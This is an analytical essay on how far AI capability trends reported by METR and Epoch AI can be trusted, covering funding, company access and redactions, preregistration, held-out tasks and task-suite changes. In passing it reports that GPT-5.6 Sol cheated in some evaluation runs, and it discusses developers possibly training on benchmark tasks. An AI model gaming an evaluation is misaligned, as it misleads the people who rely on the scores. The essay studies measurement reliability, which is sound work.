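Uneven checking can have a similar effect. Suppose the data for a new model contain ten small mistakes. Five each raise its horizon by 10%, and five each lower it by the same factor. The staff expect a strong result, so they look hardest for mistakes that could explain a weak one. They fix four of the mistakes that lower the horizon and two of those that raise it. Every fix is correct, but three mistakes that raise the horizon and one that lowers it remain. The published horizon is therefore 21% too high, or 36 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. If the staff check every model this way, all the horizons are too high but the growth rate is unaffected. If they do it only for the newest models, the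 growth rate is too high as well.

The main objection to applying these lessons to AI trends is that many of the choices barely affect the growth rate. When outside researchers reanalyzed METR's data, using different curves and ways of handling human times mostly changed the doubling time by about 10% or less. The effect in the football data was also small enough for a few choices to hide it, whereas measured horizons grew 180-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

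But some choices have large effects, including the starting year, the task suite and how runs with cheating are scored. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is also sensitive to the choice of analysis. The premise is therefore strong for claims of a recent acceleration but weak for the simpler claim that capabilities are growing quickly.

### Money

A stake is a problem for a trend only if it favours a particular result, and different stakes favour different results. METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, which it describes as "significant free tokens". It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though an earlier rule allowed some. In an undated forum post, METR's founder, Elizabeth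 Barnes, says that METR accepted donations from such employees, except senior decision-makers, and that these made up less than half of its funding.

Critics consider these rules inadequate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that free tokens are worth a great deal of money because tokens are what the companies sell. Gyges also notes that METR received a $10 million grant from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and traces the money to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, complains more broadly that many AI evaluators share funders and staff with one another and with the industry.

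Donors who worry about AI may give more when progress looks fast, so a short doubling time probably attracts more donations. METR's *Why donate?* lists the seven-month doubling time first among its achievements. But the same list includes a trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. METR reports that the early-2025 tools they used slowed them down. METR therefore also raises money with a result that makes AI look less useful, which suggests that its donors reward striking findings as well as evidence of fast progress.

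It is harder to say what funders with shares in Anthropic would prefer. Evidence of rapid progress might raise Anthropic's value, or it might lead governments to restrict the company.

### Access

METR needs AI companies' cooperation to study their unreleased models and internal records. In 2026 it assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions during it. METR let companies withdraw without public notice and challenged their redactions only when it had strong grounds. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither fully defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

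Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the shareholding requirement more clearly than the operational one, because it can't do this kind of work without the companies' data and models. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators that METR helped launch, has its own independence standard. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the Forum's standard cannot stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. The standard also does not cover evaluators with pending job offers from the company they are assessing.

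The need for access favours conclusions the company likes, which on safety questions means lenient ones. Its effect on a reported growth rate is less obvious, because a finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace could both please investors and embarrass the company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

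METR has disagreed with Anthropic in its published reviews. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These disagreements are some evidence that METR doesn't simply defer to Anthropic, although readers can't know how many milder criticisms it left out.

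Time horizons are less exposed to this pressure than risk assessments because METR can measure any public model without the developer's help, though it would have to pay for the tokens.

### Reputation, prior belief and public forecasts

The time horizon plot made METR widely known, so METR has a reason to defend the measure after it stops working well. METR would also look bad if the trend it announced turned out to be wrong, so it has a reason to find that each new model fits that trend. Even so, METR has moved away from its first headline figure of seven months, and it warned readers when TH1.1 could no longer measure the strongest models reliably.

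Prior belief could bias METR the other way. METR exists partly because its staff think humanity could lose control of advanced AI, so they may accept evidence of fast progress too easily. Its November report on Anthropic is a useful test, because the result surprised some of the staff. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate was about 2 times, which is higher than it would have been if prior belief had decided the result.

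Staff who publish forecasts have a personal stake in the numbers they predicted. Whether a fast or slow trend favors them depends on the forecast and can change within a year. METR's Ajeya Cotra made a forecast in January that Cotra later admitted was too low, so a slow measured trend would have protected Cotra's record. In November, Cotra argued that a naive extrapolation of Anthropic's acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, a view that a fast trend would now support. Cotra described the opinions as personal and disclosed not having worked on the Anthropic report or seen the unredacted version.

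These stakes are real, but they don't all favour fast growth. Donors and a staff worried about AI risk probably favour it on balance, while the desire for continuity and some of the staff's forecasts have favoured slower growth. This mix makes deliberate inflation of the trend less plausible, but the influences may not cancel out.

### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, is the best-documented case of a late disclosure. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and had access to the questions and most of the solutions.

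The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before revealing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI did not give it until the lead-up to announcing its o3 model. In OpenAI's demonstration, o3 scored just over 25%. Epoch had measured earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini at below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see solutions.

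An Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized. Epoch's contract had not barred it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch later accepted that it should have told them systematically.

In a reply in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu also mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. Besiroglu described a separate set of problems, unseen by OpenAI, that let Epoch check results independently. Epoch later made a more limited claim, describing a set of 50 problems that it was still finalizing and saying that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

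None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or that o3's score was wrong. But when OpenAI announced the score, readers did not know that the company had access to most of the answers, so they could not judge how much to trust the result. If a developer gained an advantage from such access, its next model's score on that benchmark would jump, and progress would appear to speed up. The effect on Epoch's capability index would be smaller, because the index combines dozens of benchmarks.

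### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 raises a different problem, because METR disclosed the company's influence at the top of the report. Bot Mutiny reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic supplied free tokens but paid METR nothing.

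Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing sensitive information.

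METR has worked under several different arrangements in 2026.

| METR's publication | What companies could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the post | That OpenAI had this power |
| Frontier Risk Report | Redact their own non-public information or withdraw silently, but not veto the report | Only those redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
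| Assessment of Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, and what kinds |

In the OpenAI case, METR informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

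The redactions make some of METR's findings about Anthropic much harder to check than others. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, are public enough that dprkay redrew the chart and questioned the shape of the trend. Outsiders can't check METR's judgement that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing most of it to AI, as Cotra notes. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public part. That may be true, since the most sensitive information could well be about what made research faster, but readers can't verify it.

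Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. The same problem applies to a growth estimate that might trigger a company's safety rules. Readers can learn from METR's disclosure which conclusions they can't check, and so how cautious to be, but they still don't have the missing evidence.

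### What outsiders can check

Outside scrutiny puts some constraint on METR's choices for its time horizons, because METR publishes its analysis code and the results of individual runs. Outsiders who reanalysed the data found real faults but generally confirmed rapid exponential growth.

METR has also published corrections and findings that made AI look weaker, including a curve-fitting fix that shortened Opus 4.6's time horizon and a study of patches that maintainers would reject. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's standard rule on cheating gave the shortest of the three time horizons it published.

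These examples are good evidence against deliberate inflation, but a group with a milder bias might have published them too. Suppose an unbiased group would publish a downward correction nine times out of ten, and a biased one six times out of ten. One correction would then raise a reader's probability that METR is unbiased from 50% to 60%. Several corrections would raise it further, but by less than if they were independent, because they all come from one organization with a policy of publishing its mistakes.

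The public data let outsiders check the later steps of the calculation much better than the earlier ones. Anyone can replace the logistic curve, but few can hire skilled programmers to redo eight-hour tasks. Outsiders also can't inspect the private tasks, or tell from the public data whether stronger baseliners got the harder tasks. Stretched human times and biased task selection both enter at these early steps, and they are among the errors that can change the growth rate most. The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian came out in October, before TH2, so it can't confirm the latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

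Independent measurements would be a stronger check, and the UK's AISI comes closest with its own cybersecurity tasks. But AISI is one of METR's donors, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a main author of the paper behind Epoch AI's index, now works at METR. Moving between research groups is normal in a small, specialized field, and these links don't make the results wrong. Still, agreement between METR, Epoch AI and AISI is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups, because people in connected groups may share assumptions about what to measure.

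### The case for letting designers report

Having one group design a metric and another report its trend would have a drawback, because the people who build a measure usually know its weaknesses best. In METR's note on limitations, Thomas Kwa describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought", although outsiders often treat it as a second headline figure. Kwa also had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true 50% horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half, and he corrected Jonas Moss's account of what METR's success rates mean. A separate group without this knowledge could easily put too much weight on the wrong figures.

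Few other organizations would pay for the work, because they would face similar costs to produce a number that already exists. At METR's hourly rates, the baseliners' time on the original suite alone comes to between about $126,000 and $253,000 before bonuses, excluding the cost of writing and testing the tasks. Kwa writes that METR did as little work as it could to get a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people were so expensive.

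Other ways of paying evaluators also create conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in more established industries. Fair pay would make it easier to hire enough staff, but an evaluator paid by the company it assesses has a reason to keep that company happy. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Compared with direct payment, METR's reliance on donations is a reasonable compromise.

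These are good reasons for designers to analyse and publish their own trends, but they don't justify making designers the only people who can check those trends. METR could keep both roles while giving outside researchers confidential access to its private tasks and baseline records, or while committing to an analysis plan before seeing the results.

### How much of the sceptical argument survives

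The fact that a metric's designer reported a trend is not, in general, a good reason to dismiss it. METR's choices are subject to some outside checks, and its interests don't all favour the same answer. But the designer's role does justify doubt about any claim so narrow that choices hidden from outsiders could account for it.

Hidden design choices would need to have an implausibly large effect to explain the growth in time horizons since 2023. If they had inflated Opus 4.6's horizon tenfold and left GPT-4's unchanged, horizons would still have grown 18-fold in just under three years.

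A much smaller error, made without any dishonesty, could explain the fall in the doubling time from 131 days to 3.6 months. After one year, the faster rate gives a horizon 1.46 times as long as the slower rate does. If METR overestimated the newest horizons by 46% relative to those of a year earlier, the whole difference would be spurious. The uneven checking in the earlier example would account for half of the difference.

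The doubled pace at Anthropic is similarly hard to verify. Public data support some acceleration, but its size depends on which models METR includes, and the evidence for its cause is largely redacted. To find out whether the true figure is above two, an investor or regulator would have to see the redacted evidence or ask someone other than METR to examine it.

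## Preregistered plans and held-out tasks

METR and Epoch AI can address some of these doubts while still making their own choices. They can commit to an analysis before the results exist and keep some tasks hidden until the final measurement.

A preregistration is a public, dated analysis plan that researchers file before they see the results. It limits the freedom that Gelman and Loken describe, because an analyst who has already named a starting year can't pick one that suits the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees in advance to publish the study even if the results are unexciting. Held-out tasks are tasks that developers, or the analysts who tune the test setup, don't see until the final measurement, so nobody can raise the score by training or tuning for them.

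Preregistration and held-out tasks don't correct a bad measurement. If METR preregistered human times for eight-hour tasks that were double the true values, preregistration would leave the doubling time just as wrong, although nobody could accuse METR of choosing the human times to fit the results.

### What registered reports changed in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 152 ordinary psychology articles with 71 registered reports. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

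Some of that gap could come from the kind of study, since more than half of the registered reports repeated earlier experiments, often ones that other researchers already doubted. But the rate was still only 50% among the 30 that were not replications. A harder problem is that researchers choose the format themselves and may prefer it when they are unsure of the answer. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of preventing flexible analysis, publishing negative results, and testing less likely hypotheses. It also doesn't measure what share of the hypotheses were true.

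AI capabilities are growing clearly enough that no registered report is needed to show it. In this field, the closest equivalent to a positive result is the claim that growth has sped up. Analysts may be more likely to publish when they find a break in the trend than when they fit two lines and find no difference. The psychology results are a good reason to be wary of claims of acceleration, but they don't show how far to discount them.

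### What a plan for a capability trend would fix

A useful plan would have to settle at least the choices in the table. The rules listed there are examples, and other reasonable rules would work equally well if METR announced them early enough.

| Choice | Example of a rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Task source | Draw tasks at random from a listed pool of completed work, before any AI tries them | Keeping or dropping tasks according to which models pass |
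| Models | Test every main numbered release from named developers, and list any that are missing | Leaving out awkward results |
| Human times | Assign baseliners at random, and finish all timings and estimates before the first AI run | Revising a task's length because an AI result looks odd |
| Threshold | Use the 50% horizon for the headline | Switching to whichever horizon grew faster |
| Curve | Fit a logistic curve with a shared slope, plus one named alternative | Trying many curves and reporting one |
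| Start date | Include models released after a stated day | Starting the line where growth happens to pick up |
| Suite changes | Start building a successor at a stated horizon, and score the same models on both suites | Replacing a suite when its results are inconvenient |

Random assignment would also remove the one bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for, in which stronger baseliners get the harder tasks. METR could check the curve with the diagnostic plot that Nguyen and Fithian propose, and state in advance how flat the relation between human time and difficulty may become before METR stops reporting a horizon.

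The plan also needs a procedure for handling mistakes. If METR had registered its original curve-fitting code, it would have registered the penalty that inflated strong models' horizons. A sensible rule is to publish the registered and corrected analyses side by side. The same rule would cover surprises such as the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR published several estimates.

Preregistration works only for results that don't exist yet, so it is slow. Suppose METR registers a trend today and later tests it against one new model, whose 95% interval runs from half to twice the estimate. Two forecasts then need to differ by about a factor of two before the new model's result can be strong evidence against either. Forecasts with doubling times of four and seven months differ by that much after nine months, while forecasts with doubling times of 4.3 and 3.6 months, the two most recent headline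 figures, take about 22 months. Testing more models would reduce the uncertainty, but not the errors the models share.

### Changing suites without breaking the series

Over 22 months, METR will almost certainly have to change its tasks because of saturation. TH1.1's tasks are long enough to measure horizons only up to about six hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was just below that limit, at about 4.9 hours in METR's data file, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Opus 4.6 passed the limit in February 2026, nine months before TH2 appeared. When Metavert read the file on October 6, METR's page showed no update since May 8.

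A plan would have to schedule work on the replacement suite much earlier. If a new suite takes nine months to build and horizons double every 4.3 months, the best horizon grows more than fourfold while the suite is being built. METR would need to begin when the best model's horizon reaches about 1.4 hours, which models had already passed by the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

When the new suite is ready, METR can reduce the problem by scoring the same models on both suites, as it did with TH1.1. It can then measure any jump in level between the two and remove it.

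A new suite can also stretch the scale. For models with both scores, an analyst can fit

log₂ h_new = u + v · log₂ h_old

where h_old and h_new are a model's horizons on the two suites. The constant u is a change of level, while v changes the slope: the doubling time on the new suite is the old one divided by v. For the change from TH1 to TH1.1, the doubling times since 2023 imply a v of about 1.26. METR still shows both series on its measurements page, with the older one running to November 2025, so readers can see the difference for themselves. When v is far from 1, joining old results to new ones gives a line that describes neither suite.

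Only some models can be usefully compared on both suites, because the old suite is too easy to measure the strongest models and the weakest may fail almost everything on the new one. Suppose the usable overlap consists of two models whose horizons are two doublings apart, and the ratio between each model's horizons on the two suites is uncertain by 20%. The estimate of v is then uncertain by almost a fifth, and so is any doubling time that METR converts from one suite to the other. METR could reduce this error by scoring more models of middling ability, including ones that set no records.

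### A preregistered search for a capabilities spike

An author on the forum LessWrong has already done a small preregistered analysis of METR's tasks to try to explain the "capabilities spike", the observation that current AI agents are much stronger on some tasks than others. Ryan Greenblatt has proposed that agents do best on software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need little original thinking. METR has speculated that precise specifications and similar training tasks help.

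The author put GPT-5.4 inside the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task and had it grade the task on about 25 factors. Nearly all were yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent can easily check its exact score, whether the task resembles what developers train on, and whether the agent can improve its answer in small steps. The author then took two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two from Anthropic (Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6), and calculated how far their success rates differed from the rates their success curves predicted. For example, a two-hour task counted as unusually easy for AI if the models passed it much more often than their curves predicted.

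The author refined the factors and the grading on a small subset of tasks before running the analysis on the full set. The preregistration named three factors as the most promising and a longer list as worth testing. One of the three was whether a task was easy to check and required no new ideas. Another was whether an agent could succeed by repeatedly combining known approaches, or whether the task was too straightforward to need that.

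The results were mostly null. The three main factors had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was in the opposite direction to what was expected. On the longer list, only one factor, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, was significant in the expected direction, and only barely and on only one of three metrics.

With 25 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 72%. The author widened the intervals to allow for the number of factors, but each factor could still succeed on any of three metrics. Without the preregistered list, an analyst could easily have claimed to have predicted the one success from the start.

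The author still believes in the spike and gives several reasons the analysis may have missed it. The spike may be much larger outside METR's suite, which contains only software tasks that a program can score. GPT-5.4 may have graded the factors badly, and yes-or-no answers lose information. Noise in the human times and METR's rule of scoring cheating runs as failures may also have hidden a real pattern.

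These explanations are plausible, and the wide intervals mean that the study is only weak evidence against Greenblatt's proposal. But the author would now need new tasks to test the explanations properly because, as he or she points out, it is harder to improve the method without introducing bias after seeing the full results.

### Hiding tasks from developers and from analysts

METR keeps 194 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 private so that developers can't train on them. It has published the text and solutions of the other 34 (one from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench), each with a request not to train on it. When METR tests open-weight models on private tasks, it uses only hosting companies that agree to retain no data.

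METR's separate development set keeps its staff from tuning the scaffold to the test set, on which they launch about 1,000 runs per model. This protection doesn't require keeping tasks secret from developers, since even a public task can be new to the person choosing the scaffold. Secrecy doesn't guarantee it either, because METR's staff can become thoroughly familiar with a private task after 20 models have attempted it.

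METR says that tasks sometimes need fixing partway through an evaluation, and it checks afterwards whether the model had a large enough token budget. Both practices are reasonable, but staff carry them out with some results in view and then use the same tasks for the next model. METR could keep part of the suite sealed until it retires the whole suite, but the sealed part would give a less precise estimate. If 40 tasks determine a horizon to within a factor of 2.2, 10 sealed tasks would determine it only to within a factor of almost five, so they would reveal only large distortions.

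Epoch AI's planned holdout of 50 FrontierMath problems would protect against a developer instead, because OpenAI has most of the solutions to the main set. If a model scored 25% on the main problems and OpenAI had gained nothing from its access, chance alone could still put the score on the 50 problems up to 13 percentage points higher or lower. The holdout could therefore confirm that the 25% was not entirely due to OpenAI's access, but a ten-point advantage might go unnoticed. OpenAI would also see the holdout questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

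### Claude Opus 4.6 on private tasks

Alexander Barry compared METR's results with and without the public tasks. The 50% horizons of most models changed by no more than 5% to 10%, some up and some down. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 80% horizons generally changed more, and most recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks.

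Training on the public tasks would produce this pattern. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of them. Barry then looked at the public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not already passed every time.

| Public task | Collection | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local research | HCAST | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
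| Programming contests in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Fixing an embedding | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |

Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench. In its tasks, the AI has to optimize something, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other optimization tasks that Anthropic describes in the model's documentation. Barry considers the high scores legitimate and suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

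That explanation is more likely than deliberate training, but this comparison can't confirm it. Every RE-Bench task is public and eight hours long, so removing the public tasks also removes a whole kind of work. A fair test would compare public and private tasks of the same kind and length, which would require writing new private tasks for RE-Bench. Anthropic's answer also doesn't rule out that it trained on similar tasks, which would raise the score without breaking any promise.

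Whatever the cause, the choice of tasks has a large effect on measured recent growth. If Opus 4.5 stays at 4.9 hours, the horizon on the full suite rose by 1.3 doublings in two and a half months, which implies a doubling time of 1.9 months. On private tasks it rose by 0.55 doublings, which implies a doubling time of 4.5 months, close to the trend since 2023. The apparent leap in February 2026 therefore depends on a few public tasks.

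### The March 2025 forecast as a test

Only the results of future models are impossible to tune for in advance. METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, appeared in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon at 59 minutes. The table projects forward from that model using doubling times of seven months, the paper's headline figure, and four months, roughly the pace of later estimates. tdo gives METR's figures for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives Opus 4.5's result on the original suite, rounded to four hours and 50 minutes.

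| Model | Months later | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.7 | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 32 min |
| Grok 4 | 4.5 | 1 h 32 min | 2 h 9 min | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1 h 41 min | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2 h 24 min | 4 h 41 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3 h 2 min | 7 h 5 min | about 12 h |

All five models exceeded the seven-month projection, and the four-month projection was closer overall. The first sign of this came soon, in the later version of their paper, where Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). They also revised o3's horizon from 92 minutes to 110, an increase of about a quarter of a doubling.

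The change of suite makes the conclusion less clear. METR measured the first four models on TH1 and Opus 4.6 on TH1.1, but the 59-minute starting point comes from TH1. Opus 4.5 has results on both suites. Its TH1 interval is very wide and includes both projections, while its TH1.1 interval, which Metavert gives as 2.7 to 10.4 hours, excludes the seven-month projection of 2.4 hours. But if TH1.1 put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon just 20% higher, at 71 minutes, that projection would be 2.9 hours, which is inside the interval.

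Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with a seven-month doubling time, because the projection would fall inside the model's interval only if TH1.1 raised the starting point by about 75%. Its horizon on private tasks, seven hours and 11 minutes, is almost exactly what a four-month doubling time predicts. There is therefore good evidence that growth was faster than the March 2025 headline rate, but the evidence that it was also faster than a four-month doubling time depends on the public tasks.

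METR can't claim the four-month path as a successful prediction. Its paper gave a seven-month doubling time as the main result and added that the trend might have accelerated, so either outcome would have fit. In a registered plan, METR would have named one rate as its forecast and stated what result would count against it. People also misremember forecasts. In November 2026, Newsroom America wrote that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, an error readers can catch by checking the dated paper.

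Later forecasts can be tested the same way. In early 2026, the forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Kinniment and colleagues' November estimate implies the same tenfold growth, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

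On January 14, Cotra published the 24-hour forecast for the end of 2026. METR replaced TH1 two weeks later and has since introduced TH2, so the suite that can measure the outcome is now two versions later than the one Cotra had in mind. Forecasters could avoid this problem by naming the suite in advance and saying how, if METR replaces it, they will convert the result using models that METR has scored on both suites.
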